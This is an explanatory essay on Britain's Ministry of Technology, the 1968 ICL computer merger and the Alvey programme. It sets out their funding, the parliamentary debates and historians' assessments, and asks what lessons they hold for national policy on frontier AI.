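# Mintech, ICL and Alvey: what Britain's state technology programmes teach about governing frontier AI

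## What were Mintech, ICL and Alvey, and why are they raised in debates about AI?

Mintech, ICL and Alvey were three attempts by the British state to strengthen the country's computing between 1964 and 1988. Mintech was the Ministry of Technology, which Harold Wilson's Labour government created to bring new technology into industry. ICL, or International Computers Limited, was formed in 1968 when the ministry backed a merger of Britain's main computer makers. The Alvey programme was a £350 million scheme in which companies and universities worked together on information technology research from 1983 to 1988. It was named after John Alvey, the BT executive who led the inquiry behind it, and began under Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, more than twelve years after Mintech had closed.

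Alvey spent part of its money on AI research, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Mintech and ICL had no direct link to AI. They come up because ministers now have a similar worry about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), which is that Britain will depend on foreign firms for something it cannot do without.

### The sequence, 1964 to 1990

- October 1964: Wilson set up the ministry under Frank Cousins, a trade union leader, and made it responsible for the computer industry.
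- 1965: Cousins announced up to £5 million of public money to help International Computers and Tabulators (ICT), a British manufacturer, bring out a new range of machines.
- July 1966: Tony Benn replaced Cousins as minister.
- March 1968: Benn announced that ICT and the computer business of English Electric would merge to form ICL. Hansard for 21 March 1968, the official record of Parliament, gives the public contribution as £17 million over five years.
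- October 1970: Edward Heath's Conservative government folded the ministry into a new Department of Trade and Industry.
- 1980: the state ceased to be a part-owner of ICL, according to Archives of IT, which collects the history of British computing.
- 1981: ICL ran into a financial crisis. The government guaranteed its loans, and the company negotiated access to chip technology from Fujitsu, of Japan.
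- 1983: Alvey began.
- 1984: Standard Telephones and Cables, a British telecommunications company, bought ICL.
- 1988: the government rejected a successor to Alvey and put more emphasis on a European research programme, ESPRIT.
- 1990: Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL.

### The worry about dependence

The American manufacturer IBM dominated the computer market in the 1960s. When an MP asked in March 1968 whether the merged company would be a monopoly, Benn answered that "with I.B.M. at 100 the new corporation will be only five". ICL would still be the largest company outside the United States that specialised in commercial and scientific computers.

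Benn explained the reasoning three months later, in a debate on 21 June 1968 (Hansard). The computer market had grown in value by more than 25 per cent a year for ten years, and he expected that to continue. Unless British factories supplied a substantial part of the growth, imports would weigh heavily on the balance of payments. American makers had a large home market, enlarged by defence and space spending, so they could spread their research costs over far more sales. Benn concluded that Britain could not afford "to depend wholly on foreign or foreign-controlled manufacturers".

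By the early 1980s governments feared competition from Japan. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation programme, a ten-year effort to build a computer that would solve problems by handling concepts rather than numbers. The United States responded with a military programme and an industrial consortium, the European Community with ESPRIT, and Britain with Alvey. Britain's trade deficit in information technology had already reached £300 million by 1980. ICL, the company Mintech had fostered to keep Britain independent, was by then turning to a Japanese supplier.

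Liz Kendall used almost the same wording as Benn in a speech at Bloomberg a couple of months after she became Technology Secretary, calling AI far too important "to depend entirely on other countries". Benn said "wholly" and Kendall said "entirely", so both objected only to total dependence and left open how much reliance on foreign suppliers a country can accept.

### What a state can do about it

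ICL's share of the £17 million included £13.5 million in grants for research and development. The company would receive the full sum only if it raised its own research spending by an agreed minimum.

The remaining £3.5 million bought shares, which gave the government 10.5 per cent of the company and the right to nominate a director. The government paid a tenth of the price at the start and owed the rest in 1972. As a shareholder, it would gain if the company prospered and could lose its stake if the company failed. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Kendall introduced a present-day investor of this kind, the Sovereign AI Fund, which has £500 million for AI companies.

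The state can also encourage firms to merge, hoping to create a national champion, a company the state favours to help it compete with foreign leaders. In 1966 Cousins said that the government would welcome "rationalisation" of the computer industry but left the first move to the firms. The MP John Biffen feared a "shotgun marriage" (Hansard, 28 June 1966). By 1968 the ministry was supplying money and taking part in the technical talks, and the President of the Board of Trade had decided not to refer the merger to the Monopolies Commission, then the competition authority.

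Procurement preference means that public bodies buy from a domestic supplier even when a foreign product is cheaper or better. In Hansard for 27 March 1968, Benn said the government's policy was to buy its computers from British firms "whenever reasonably possible". In June he said the aim was to buy machines made in Britain, including those made by subsidiaries of foreign companies. The second version would help foreign-owned factories in Britain, which the first would put at a disadvantage. The same ambiguity arises today when ministers speak of British data centres, which a foreign company may own.

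Alvey relied on one tool, joint research. It brought rival firms and universities together for pre-competitive research, which is work on underlying technologies before any firm turns them into products. The government paid £200 million of the £350 million cost and industry paid the rest. Nearly 200 of the more than 300 projects combined company and university teams. Luke Georghiou, a University of Manchester academic who helped to evaluate the programme, attributes the reliance on joint research to a "Thatcherite aversion" to helping firms with anything close to the market.

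In a public laboratory, the state employs the researchers itself. Benn counted the computing work of government research establishments as part of his support for the industry. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, is a current example of a public laboratory.

Regulation, meaning binding rules on what firms may do, played little part in the three computing programmes, apart from the decision to allow the ICL merger. Regulation of AI is still being debated. According to Hansard for 22 January 2026, the government told the House of Lords that it would back its regulators "to act decisively when required".

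### Three aims that people confuse

A government may want to build an industry, so that companies based in the country make the technology and earn the profits. It may want to secure access, so that its citizens, firms and armed forces can use the technology whoever makes it. Or it may want to make the technology safe, so that it does not harm its users or anyone else.

Benn kept the first two apart. He wanted a British-owned manufacturer, but he assured MPs that he had no intention of pursuing "cybernetic autarchy", or doing without foreign computers, because Britain gained too much from foreign technology. A witness to a House of Commons committee recently made the same distinction about AI. He said that Britain will not soon make chips like those of the American company Nvidia, so it has to obtain enough of them, and that he had negotiated for 100,000. That policy secures access to chips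 but does not build a British chip industry.

The aims of supporting industry and giving people access to the equipment they need can also conflict. Alvey's managers bought British computers in bulk for the research teams, which helped the manufacturers, but some researchers complained that the machines were unsuitable and held up their work.

Kendall combined all three aims in *24 Months* (2026), an essay she wrote as Technology Secretary. She wanted a trillion-pound company for growth and for "a seat at the global table". She also argued that her department found it harder to protect children on social media because none of the major platforms had developed in Britain. In effect, she was claiming that building an industry helps to make a technology safe. This is plausible, since a government has more power over a firm with its headquarters and staff in the country. But a government also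 has reasons to be lenient with a national champion in which it has invested, which the essay does not address.

The British computing programmes offer evidence about industry and access, but very little about safety. Alvey aimed to develop advanced technology, consolidate a fragmented sector and improve Britain's competitive position. Benn argued for ICL on grounds of trade, scale and independence. Neither Alvey nor ICL was meant to prevent harm from computers.

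### Who makes the comparison

People who make or advise on AI policy have drawn the parallel. In 2017 the House of Lords appointed a committee to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Its last evidence session covered, among other subjects, "whether lessons can be learned from history". One witness, David Edgerton, a historian of technology at King's College London, read out a passage on computers and automation without at first naming the speaker. It came from Wilson's "white heat" speech of 1963, the year before Wilson founded Mintech. According to the House of Lords transcript, Edgerton called most such rhetoric "reheated nonsense". Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* reported that he also warned against nationalistic approaches to AI and recalled "massive over-investment" in supersonic flight and atomic energy.

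The committee also commissioned a history of British AI policy over the previous 40 years from Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London. It appeared in April 2018 as an appendix to the House of Lords report *AI in the UK*, and the committee wrote that her work had informed its recommendations. Most of the appendix deals with Alvey, which she called the country's first and last major government-funded AI project. She compared it with the Japanese, American and European programmes of the same decade, and concluded that pre-competitive research had enlarged the research community but had not been enough to make the industry competitive. She also argued that governments should state short-term and long-term objectives at the outset, evaluate programmes over the long term, and have outside experts look at past failures as well as successes.

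Georghiou, responding to the Lords report in 2018, thought the danger for AI was repeating Alvey's attempt to develop an industry "solely with an R&D initiative". He wanted training and user involvement alongside the research.

Kendall drew a bolder lesson in *24 Months*, presenting the 1970s as a model. She cited the Callaghan government's investment in Inmos, a semiconductor start-up, and wrote that Britain should have made fifty such decisions since. She called the investment a "procurement decision", but she was describing the state putting money into a company. That carries different risks from procurement, because a government that buys shares may end up with nothing, whereas one that buys chips at least receives them.

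Mike Maddison, chief executive of the security firm NCC Group, also drew the parallel when he responded to Kendall's April 2026 speech on AI sovereignty. He said the question was not new and went back to the 1960s (NCC Group, *UK Minister speech on AI sovereignty*, 2026).

### How to test a lesson

Edgerton and Kendall drew opposite advice from the same few decades, so historical examples settle little by themselves. In *What is science for* (2020), a study of a 1970s dispute over AI research, Jon Agar describes his work as part of an effort to base policy recommendations on historical evidence. To apply a lesson from the past to AI, one has to identify the mechanism that caused the outcome and check whether it is also at work in AI.

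Suppose IBM and ICL each spend £100 million developing a new range, and IBM sells twenty times as much, which is roughly the ratio Benn gave. ICL then has to recover twenty times as much of the development cost from each sale. Scale matters here because a firm must bear a large cost before its first sale, however few customers follow. Training a frontier model is a cost of this kind. Kendall said the computing power used for training was growing four- to fivefold a year, and four years at the lower rate is a 256-fold increase. So scale matters in AI too, but much more for building an industry than for access. By Kendall's account, the cost of using AI has been falling about tenfold a year, which helps a country that only buys it.

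Other mechanisms may not apply to AI. ICT and English Electric sold machines that worked very differently, and their merged company, ICL, had to keep supporting both ranges while it designed a third that could take over work from either. Whether merging AI companies would face a similar problem depends on how easily their customers can switch models. Anyone citing ICL's trouble with its two ranges as a warning against AI mergers would first need evidence on this.

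Judging Alvey also requires knowing what the programme itself caused, which evaluators call additionality. Some of its money was not new, since its work on chip design followed a similar programme that the Ministry of Defence had already planned. Large participating firms such as GEC and Plessey were losing ground, but their decline does not show that the research failed. Nobody followed up the official evaluation to find out what Alvey had achieved in the long run.

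The cases are few, come from one country and are not independent. ICL was a product of Mintech, and Plessey, which took 18 per cent of ICL in 1968, was later a leading participant in Alvey. Historians and ministers also tend to remember the programmes that ended in striking success or failure. A handful of such cases can show that a mechanism operated, and one clear failure can refute a claim that a policy always works. But they cannot show how often state investments succeed, and a call for fifty more such investments depends on that rate.

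## What did the Ministry of Technology change?

Mintech brought most of the state's industrial research, and most of its dealings with industry, into one department. It did much less to change where the research money went. Its most lasting effect was probably that ministers and officials stopped believing that too little research was holding British industry back.

### How Wilson built the department

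Harold Wilson's government kept expanding the ministry for five years. Its first minister, Frank Cousins, had never sat in Parliament when he took the job, and he resigned over the government's bill to control prices and incomes. His successor, Tony Benn, stayed until Labour lost the June 1970 election. The National Archives' *Records of the Ministry of Technology* lists what the ministry gained under the two men.

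| Date | What Mintech took over | Previous owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | National Research Development Corporation (NRDC), which financed inventions | Board of Trade |
| 1964–65 | Atomic Energy Authority, which designed nuclear reactors and weapons | Department of Education and Science |
| 1964–65 | Responsibility for computers, machine tools, electronics and telecommunications | Board of Trade, Ministry of Aviation, Post Office |
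| 1965 | Most of the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research (DSIR), with many of its laboratories | DSIR itself, which closed |
| 1966 | The rest of mechanical and electrical engineering, shipbuilding, investment grants | Board of Trade |
| February 1967 | The aircraft industry and aerospace research | Ministry of Aviation |
| October 1969 | Fuel and power, iron and steel | Ministry of Power |
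| October 1969 | Industrial policy, with the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation | Department of Economic Affairs |

In *What has British science policy really been*, a chapter from the British Academy's *Lessons from the History of UK Science Policy* (2019), Edgerton (2020) regards the takeover of the Ministry of Aviation as the most important of these steps. It made Mintech responsible for buying most defence equipment and by far the largest state spender on research and development. Within two and a half years of its founding, Mintech, which was meant for ordinary industry, drew most of its staff from the Ministry of Aviation.

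### The money and the staff

The research bodies Mintech inherited were weighted heavily towards atomic energy and aviation. In 1962, before the ministry existed, the state spent £151.6 million on civil research and development, according to a table in Tom Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023). The table comes from an article by Maurice Dean, one of the officials who set up Mintech. The Atomic Energy Authority had £50.0 million, or 33 per cent, and the Ministry of Aviation £24.7 million, or 16 per cent. The DSIR, whose laboratories served most other industries, had £21.4 million, and universities and learned societies together had £24.0 million. Mintech ended up with bodies that had spent more than 60 per cent of the civil money, less the DSIR's academic grants, which went to a new Science Research Council. Defence research came on top of this.

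The staff figures follow the same pattern. In April 1968 the ministry had 22,495 non-industrial (non-manual) staff, and Hansard (1968) gives the number transferred from the Ministry of Aviation as 17,930. By February 1969 the total, including manual workers, was 34,500. Benn told the Commons that 20,500 of them worked on aerospace and nuclear matters and 5,280 on "industrial services" (Hansard 1969), so about 15 per cent of the staff did the work closest to the ministry's original purpose. The total must exclude the Atomic Energy Authority's own workforce, which Kelsey puts at over 41,000 in the early 1960s.

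In April 1970 the ministry employed 37,870 people, and the parliamentary estimates for 1969–70 allowed £67.6 million for staff (Hansard, 1970). The increase over the previous year came from reorganisation, with about 4,000 people due to arrive from other departments in autumn 1969 (Hansard, 1969). Without them the ministry would have shrunk slightly.

### Four ways of helping industry

The first was to pay for development. Defence ministries had long paid firms to develop equipment before anyone could sell it, and according to Kelsey, Wilson's programme began as an attempt to use such methods for civil purposes. Cousins offered the computer maker ICT this kind of funding in 1965.

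The NRDC did something similar for inventions, especially those from public laboratories. It put money into the hovercraft and the antibiotic cephalosporin. In the February 1968 debate reported in Hansard's *Industrial Expansion Bill*, Benn challenged his opponents to say where either would have been without the NRDC. The question was fair, but nobody in the exchange produced evidence on whether a private investor would have stepped in, or on what the taxpayer got back.

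The state laboratories were the second instrument, and few of them fit the popular idea of high technology. The Fire Research Station at Boreham Wood had 183 staff and cost £420,000 a year. It had furnaces big enough to test full-size walls, floors and columns, and a wind tunnel for studying fires in wind. Mintech sponsored it jointly with the insurers' Fire Offices' Committee. Insurers could use the results, so it had a customer from the start, which many other laboratories lacked.

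Mintech advised industry mainly through arrangements it inherited from the DSIR, which had circulated technical information and paid grants to research associations. Each association served a whole industry, so a grant did not favour any one firm. The article *The Ministry of Technology and Technical Information* describes the new element as a change of attitude. Governments had kept science at arm's length from the main machinery of the state to protect its integrity. Science was now, in words the article quotes, in industrial policy "right up to the neck", and Mintech's job was to bring the laboratories and industry together.

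Benn thought the powers he had inherited were too narrow and called them a "rag-bag". He could pay to launch an airliner, but in most other industries he could only offer research and development contracts. The Industrial Expansion Act 1968, the fourth instrument, allowed ministers to put up to £100 million, or £150 million if the Commons agreed, into industrial projects through loans, grants or shares. A project had to benefit the economy by raising efficiency, adding capacity or advancing technology, and it had to be unable to go ahead without government support. The Commons voted on each scheme separately.

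The last condition was meant to stop the state from paying for what firms would have done anyway, but it also excluded the safest projects. In the same debate, Cranley Onslow, a Conservative MP, warned that the firms that applied would often be those whose projects could not earn an acceptable profit, and that Benn would collect "more and more lame ducks". Benn, who had just said that the object was "to pick winners", accepted that this was a fair point. His safeguard was an advisory committee of people with industrial experience. Sir Keith Joseph, replying for the opposition, said that "A Bill to lend and often lose the money of the taxpayer" would be a more accurate title.

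The index in Hansard's *Industrial Expansion Act* lists Commons debates on three schemes in 1968. One was the merger that created ICL. The others were aluminium smelters at Invergordon in Scotland and on Anglesey in Wales. The Board of Trade offered loans of up to £30 million and £33 million respectively for the smelters at 7 per cent interest, and the companies got nuclear generating capacity earmarked for their use (Hansard (1968)). The minister in charge told MPs they were launching "in effect, a new industry", though he added that Britain had opened two small smelters around 1900 (Hansard (1968)). Nicholas Ridley, a Conservative critic, put the total public support for the country's three new smelters at £110 million.

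After that the Act fell idle. Ministers made no new schemes between their annual report of July 1969 and the following May, when an MP asked Benn for a list and was told "None" (Hansard (1970)). The Act still mattered, because the two smelter loans alone could use up £63 million of the first £100 million. But Benn had defended it by talking about computers and advanced machine tools, and most of the money went to a bulk metal.

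### The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation

The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation (IRC), the government's main agency for mergers, answered to a department other than the Ministry of Technology until October 1969. Parliament approved it in 1966. It had about thirty staff and worked rather like a merchant bank. It looked for companies that would compete better if they combined, then brokered the deal and sometimes put in its own money. In electrical engineering, it helped English Electric combine with Elliott Automation and helped GEC take over AEI. It also worked on the merger that produced the carmaker British Leyland. Its officials urged the Board of Trade not to send such deals to the Monopolies Commission.

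Benn had to explain why he needed new powers when the IRC and the NRDC already existed. He said the NRDC could back only what was technologically new, so it could not support a project that used familiar technology, even one with good export prospects. The IRC's main task was to rationalise existing firms, and some industries needed something else. Frank Kearton, the IRC's chairman, agreed to chair the advisory committee under the new Act, so that the two corporations could decide whether they wanted to join a scheme. Accountability also differed, since the IRC used its own judgement on each deal, whereas Benn had to ask the Commons every time.

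The IRC took part in perhaps 20 to 25 mergers a year. British companies completed 598 acquisitions in 1968 alone, so the IRC was involved in a small share of the reorganisation of British industry, although some of its deals were among the largest. Growing larger did not reliably make companies better. GEC's managers, for example, showed little interest in exports or in integrating the businesses they had bought. Edward Heath's government dissolved the IRC in 1971.

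### The plan for the laboratories, and the end of the ministry

In January 1970 Benn published a Green Paper, a document for public discussion, called *Industrial Research and Development in Government Laboratories*. He proposed a British Research and Development Corporation to absorb Mintech's industrial laboratories and what remained of the Atomic Energy Authority, including its sites at Harwell, Culham and Risley. He told MPs that the corporation could not start before 1972 (Hansard (1970)). Industry would increasingly decide what the laboratories studied, and their budgets would depend on what the government, public bodies and firms commissioned (Hansard (1970)). Until then a laboratory had mostly received its money from a department and then looked for useful work to do.

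The Conservative MP David Howell thought the plan was "on the wrong tack". He argued that the government was looking for work for its laboratories when it should have been moving industrial research back into industry. His party won the election before Benn reached a decision. In July the new ministers said they were reviewing the laboratories in light of comments on Labour's paper (Hansard (1970)), and the corporation was never set up.

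The ministry did not last either. In October 1970 Heath merged it with the Board of Trade and gave aerospace research and buying to a new Ministry of Aviation Supply. Four laboratories, including the Fire Research Station, moved to the Department of the Environment in January 1971.

The idea behind the Green Paper survived the reorganisation. In 1971 Lord Rothschild, who reviewed government research for Heath, proposed that departments should act as customers, saying what research they wanted, and laboratories as contractors. Edgerton regards the changes of the 1970s as a more radical version of what Labour had begun.

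### Was Britain an anti-scientific state?

Historians and politicians long treated Mintech as part of a story of national decline. In that account, a British elite with little feeling for science or industry failed to invest in either, the economy fell behind, and Wilson's ministry was a brief, failed attempt at modernisation. *Britain's 20th-century industrial revolution* (Kidd, 2018) reports that Keith Joseph, who had opposed Benn's bill, was so taken with Martin Wiener's *English Culture and the Decline of the Industrial Spirit* (1981) that he gave a copy to every member of Margaret Thatcher's Cabinet. Correlli Barnett's *The Audit of War* (1986) was similarly popular with her ministers. An essay in the London Review of Books described this as surprising, because Barnett was an economic nationalist and not a Thatcherite.

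Edgerton attacked this account in "The 'White Heat' Revisited" (1996). He argues that the post-war state was already spending heavily on research, and that advisers inside Mintech came to see that a lack of research was not the problem. They noticed that countries that spent more on research did not grow faster. Kelsey agrees and goes further, arguing that Mintech "decisively brought an end" to the age of great state technology projects, such as Concorde and Britain's own nuclear reactor design.

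The evidence is firmly against the claim that Britain neglected research. The £151.6 million of 1962 came from a Conservative government, two years before Mintech existed, and it excluded defence. Edgerton points out that research spending reached its highest share of national income in the early 1960s, just when complaints about its inadequacy were loudest. Until the late 1960s Britain stood out in Europe for how much research it did. Benn, as Minister of Technology, said much the same to the Commons in February 1968. He called the country's research capability "formidable indeed" and said its commercial performance had not matched the money spent. Benn had a reason to say this, because he was asking for powers that went beyond research, but he was contradicting the argument on which Labour had founded his department.

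A defender of the older view could more plausibly argue that Britain spent enough on research but spent it on the wrong things, such as warplanes, reactors and supersonic airliners. Economists including Christopher Freeman made this case in the 1980s, and the 1962 figures give it some support, since half the civil money went to atomic energy and aviation. Edgerton replies that Mintech did shift effort away from defence and prestige projects, so spending on them cannot explain what followed. This is weaker than his first argument, because the shift was partial and research money can take many years to affect an industry. The lack of a link between national research spending and growth does not settle the question either, because a country can also grow by adopting what others have discovered.

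Ministers and senior officials began to turn against prestige projects under Mintech, but most of the cuts came later. The Green Paper shows that ministers no longer trusted government engineers to choose what to research, and by 1970 senior Mintech officials wanted to cancel Concorde. Yet in February 1969 three-fifths of the staff still worked on aerospace and nuclear matters, and Benn used the Industrial Expansion Bill to finance Concorde's production. Kelsey's other article, *The Retreat from 'High Technology' in Post-War Britain*, places the significant shift in the 1970s, after the ministry had gone.

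Space research followed a similar course. Butler (2016), in *National prestige and in(ter)dependence*, a doctoral thesis based on British and Australian archives, traced two satellite launchers that Conservative governments began in the early 1960s, one British and the other a European project with Britain as a leading member. Wilson's government kept both going, though from 1966 it threatened almost every year to leave the European project. Heath's government cancelled the British launcher, Black Arrow, in July 1971, and then expanded satellite research using foreign rockets. Butler concludes that officials were choosing new areas of research and that the cancellations were not a sign of decline. Butler's support is useful because Kelsey relies heavily on Edgerton's books and thanks Edgerton for his help.

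The number of government scientists is another reason not to give Mintech too much credit for the retreat. Ledgerwood (2023), in *'We lost a type of job for a type of person in this country'*, found that government departments employed around 18,000 scientific civil servants throughout the years from 1967, when Benn was minister, to 1980, ten years after Mintech closed. This conflicts with Kelsey's claim that Labour ran down "the state research corps", although the count covers only departments and so would miss cuts at the Atomic Energy Authority. The number then fell to about 7,300 by 1997, partly because some laboratories moved into the private sector along with their staff.

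## Why did the government merge Britain's computer makers into one company?

The government merged them because American manufacturers were taking over the British market, and ministers believed that a British computer maker could survive only if the country had just one. American firms sold very few computers in Britain in the 1950s, but by 1967 they had nearly 70 per cent of the market, and IBM alone had more than 40 per cent. These figures come from Campbell-Kelly (1988), *ICL Company Research and Development Part 2*, a history published in ICL's own technical journal that draws on the company's archives.

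### How nine businesses became two

Companies had been merging for years before the government stepped in. Our Computer Heritage's *BTM, ICT and ICL* explains that British Tabulating Machine and Powers-Samas both began by selling American punched-card equipment, which sorted and added up data stored as holes in cards. The two companies merged in January 1959 to form ICT, which had nearly 20,000 employees but earned only a tenth of its revenue from computers. That October IBM announced the 1401, a business computer it could deliver within a year. ICT's nearest equivalent would take two to three years to deliver.

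ICT needed better designs and an electronics factory, so it took over other firms' computer businesses. It took on GEC's computer development staff in 1961, EMI's computer business in 1962 and most of Ferranti's in 1963. EMI and Ferranti wanted to leave the industry because it needed more capital than they were prepared to risk. The Ferranti deal gave ICT 1,900 staff, Europe's largest computer factory and the FP6000, a medium-sized machine that Ferranti's Canadian subsidiary had developed.

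English Electric, an electrical engineering group, built up the rival company. It had discussed a merger with ICT in 1961, but the two could not agree on who would control the merged company. In 1963 it took over Leo Computers, which had grown out of an office computer built for the catering company J. Lyons, and the next year it added the computer work of its own Marconi division. It took over Elliott-Automation in June 1967, after Elliott had lost much of its defence work when the government cancelled the TSR-2 military aircraft.

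### Two ranges that could not run the same programs

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs. A customer could move to a bigger machine without rewriting its software, and every other manufacturer had to respond.

An ICT team was visiting RCA, an American company whose technology ICT was licensed to use, when the news came. Within a week RCA decided to copy IBM's instruction set, the basic operations that make up every program. ICT refused to follow. Its planners reasoned that customers would choose a copy only if it was cheaper or better than IBM's own machine, and ICT could not expect to beat IBM on cost or get ahead of a company it was imitating. ICT also could not survive the wait for RCA's machines. Instead, it expanded the FP6000 into the 1900 series, announced the range in September 1964 and delivered the first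 machine four months later.

English Electric instead sent a team to RCA in November 1964 and based its own range, System 4, on RCA's copy of the IBM design. The two British ranges therefore had different instruction sets and stored text differently. The 1900 series used six bits for each character, which saved memory, while System 4 used eight, as IBM did. Customers switching between the two ranges had to convert their programs and data.

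The government may have missed its best chance to prevent a second British computer range. In the month that English Electric's team went to RCA, Frank Cousins, then Minister of Technology, urged ICT and English Electric to combine. ICT had already launched its range, but English Electric had not yet chosen one. The talks failed, and by September 1965 Britain had two ranges. Public bodies, including the Post Office and the electricity boards, then ordered large machines from English Electric's System 4 range, so the state became a major customer of the range that made a merger harder.

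### The offer of a third range

The ministry asked S. John Pears, a senior partner at the accountants Cooper Brothers, to investigate both companies. In September 1966 he advised firmly against a merger, because their computer ranges were incompatible and both firms were too committed to them to change course.

Tony Benn, who had just replaced Cousins, tried a different approach. In April 1967 his ministry offered a grant of around £25 million to develop a new range of computers for the early 1970s to replace both existing ranges. This would meet Pears's objection only if the new computers could take over work from both ranges. Otherwise customers replacing an old machine would have no particular reason to choose a British one.

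Engineers from the two companies spent three days in a London hotel in July 1967 studying whether a new range of computers could accept work from both companies' existing ranges. They saw no obvious reason why it should be impossible and thought the chances good, but wrote that the sacrifices in competitiveness needed to achieve it "cannot yet be estimated". Benn was more confident in June 1968, when he told the Commons that the experts had concluded the new range could do this "without difficulty". Campbell-Kelly dates the start of serious design work to early 1969, so Benn had no detailed design to support his claim.

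In August 1967 Plessey, a telecommunications equipment maker that expected computers and telephone networks to converge, demanded a large share of the new company. Plessey had plenty of cash, so the Treasury cut the proposed grant roughly in half. Sir Arthur Humphreys, ICL's first managing director, recalled that Benn had described the government's mixture of pressure and money as "a golden rod". According to *A Brief History of ICL*, he added that "the rod caused some pain" but there was very little gold.

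### What the government paid and what it got

Prices have risen roughly twentyfold since 1968, so the £17 million of public money is worth about £340 million today. Research grants, spread over four years, made up about £270 million of that, and the shares £70 million. The sum was large compared with earlier state support. Jeremy Bray, Benn's junior minister, told MPs that all previous government support for the computer industry since the late 1940s came to £11.6 million.

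The government held 10.5 per cent of the company, ICT's former shareholders 53.5 per cent, and English Electric and Plessey 18 per cent each. Plessey paid £3 a share for its six million shares, or £18 million in all, while the government paid £1 a share. Bray said the government paid less in recognition of the research grants. In return for the discount, the government would receive no dividends for the first two years.

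When Benn announced the terms in March, the Conservative MP Sir Gerald Nabarro asked why the stock market could not have supplied the money. Benn replied that the City would not provide research funds of this kind (Hansard, 21 March 1968). Plessey's investment weakens this answer a little, because a private company was putting in more than the state. But Plessey was buying into a business that expected a research grant, and might not have paid as much without one.

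### The argument for a single company

The Commons debated the scheme on 21 June 1968, ten days after Benn published a White Paper on it (Hansard, 11 June 1968), and approved it without a vote. Benn argued that a larger company could spread its research costs over more machines, that Britain needed a manufacturer under British control, and that the country could support only one.

A merger could spread research costs over more sales. If two firms each spend £20 million developing a range of computers and each sell 500 machines, they must recover £40,000 in research costs per machine. If a merged firm spends £20 million on a single range and sells all 1,000 machines, it must recover only £20,000 per machine. The saving depends on the merged firm dropping one of the ranges and keeping the customers who had bought it.

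ICL could not do this for years, because it had to support both ranges while it designed the new one. It had also promised to sell and service a range that came from Elliott, and to develop a very large computer for government departments and universities. David Price, who led for the Conservatives, feared the large computer would take money and effort from the new range. He suggested putting it in a separate subsidiary with its own accounts. Bray called the idea interesting but made no commitment.

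The merger did not make the company much bigger either. Benn expected ICL to export £26 million of computers that year, which he said was a quarter of ICL's total business or a third of ICT's alone. Those fractions imply a turnover of about £78 million for ICT and £104 million for ICL, an increase of only a third. IBM's sales in 1968 were $6.9 billion, according to Time's *Washington's Challenge to IBM*. The table converts dollars at the exchange rates of the time.

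| | British company | IBM | IBM as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, 1968 | ICL: about £104 million | about £2.9 billion | 28 |
| Research and development for the main range | ICT, 1900 series: about £20 million | System/360: about £180 million | 9 |
| Programming effort on an operating system | ICT, GEORGE 3: about 100 person-years | OS/360: about 5,000 person-years | 50 |

The lower two rows come from Campbell-Kelly, who warns against concluding that ICT was nine times as efficient. IBM developed its own disc drives and most of its electronic components, whereas ICT bought them from other firms, so their development did not appear in its research budget. He does think ICT was more careful with money, and he reports that GEORGE 3 was generally considered the better operating system. His account appeared in a journal published by ICL and may be biased in ICT's favour, but the gap in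 programming effort still suggests that a small firm did not need to match IBM's spending to produce something usable.

Price accepted that scale mattered but thought Britain was too small a market to provide it. Britain had about 1,400 computers in use at the end of 1967, compared with 35,000 in the United States. He argued that Europe was the smallest workable market and that the two British firms should have looked for European partners. He also quoted Benn, who had told the House two months earlier that "European scale industries are essential" in computers and other fields.

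Benn said he had considered this and decided that two small British firms with different technologies would make poor partners for anyone. Eric Lubbock, a Liberal, supported him, arguing that European companies would rather work with one strong British firm. Bray added that separate European alliances would have left customers with several incompatible systems, which would be "sheer hell for the computer users". These were sensible reasons to merge at home first, but they did not explain how ICL would cover its costs until it found a European partner.

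Officials in these years also valued size for its own sake. Gandy and Edwards (2018), in *Enterprise vs Product Logic*, studied the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation's files on its electrical industry mergers and found that it concentrated on the scale and management of companies, largely ignoring whether the merged firms would make products that customers wanted. Benn's ministry did better, because it identified the difficulty with the products. Benn told MPs that the ICL merger had become mainly a technical problem, which was why the corporation, with no research grants to offer, had played no part in the final arrangements. But the ministry went ahead with the merger before anyone had solved that problem.

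### How independent was the industry?

Price said that the country's first priority should be to use computers well, and that having its own manufacturer came second and should never override it. He did not reject Benn's argument about imports and dependence on foreign manufacturers, and he would pay somewhat more for a British machine, but he wanted to know how much more.

Lubbock thought the exports showed that buyers of British computers lost nothing by choosing them. The exports were fair evidence for the medium-sized machines that ICT sold abroad, but Price's doubts were mainly about large ones. Price also repeated a journalist's warning that civil servants would find it hard to give impartial technical advice on computers when the government owned part of one supplier. Bray answered that nobody had suggested an obviously better way of buying computers.

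Nobody in the debate dwelt on how much of the technology was already American. System 4 was a British version of an RCA design. ICT imported the fast magnetic tape units and disc drives for its 1900 series and did not advertise this at the launch. A British-owned company could still decide what to develop and where to employ people, which had some value. But it could not protect the country from an interruption in supplies from the United States, so it offered less independence than Benn implied.

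### The weakest claim

The weakest part of the case was the idea that Britain could support one manufacturer. Ministers had good evidence that two were too many, but it did not show that one would be enough. System 4 won only £3 million of orders in the year after its launch, the same as the smallest 1900 model alone, and its development costs caused heavy losses for English Electric in 1966.

ICT was the best evidence that a British company might be able to compete with IBM on a much smaller budget. By spring 1966 it was making a profit, and it had built a successful range for a small part of what IBM spent. However, it had done so by extending a machine that already worked. ICL had to design a new range that was competitive in its own right and could also take over work from two unrelated families of computers, and the engineers had said they could not estimate how much performance they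 would lose by providing that compatibility.

A smaller company could also have specialised. Control Data, an American firm, had become the leader in very large computers by competing with IBM where IBM was weakest, and Benn named it in March as one of the four companies bigger than ICL. American defence spending may have made this easier than it would have been in Britain. Control Data's success still showed that a manufacturer did not need to offer a full range to survive, but ministers chose to compete with IBM across most of the market.

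The government also knew very little about how much money ICL would need. In the Lords, Lord Gladwyn asked whether ICL's research funds would compare with IBM's. Lord Shackleton, for the government, said he did not quite understand the reference to IBM, and observed that IBM had about three-quarters of world production (Hansard (1968)). In the Commons, the Conservative John Osborn said that IBM spent roughly ICL's entire turnover on research. The grant came to about £3.4 million a year, the amount the Treasury would accept after Plessey became involved. It proved far too small, and governments later had to add to it.

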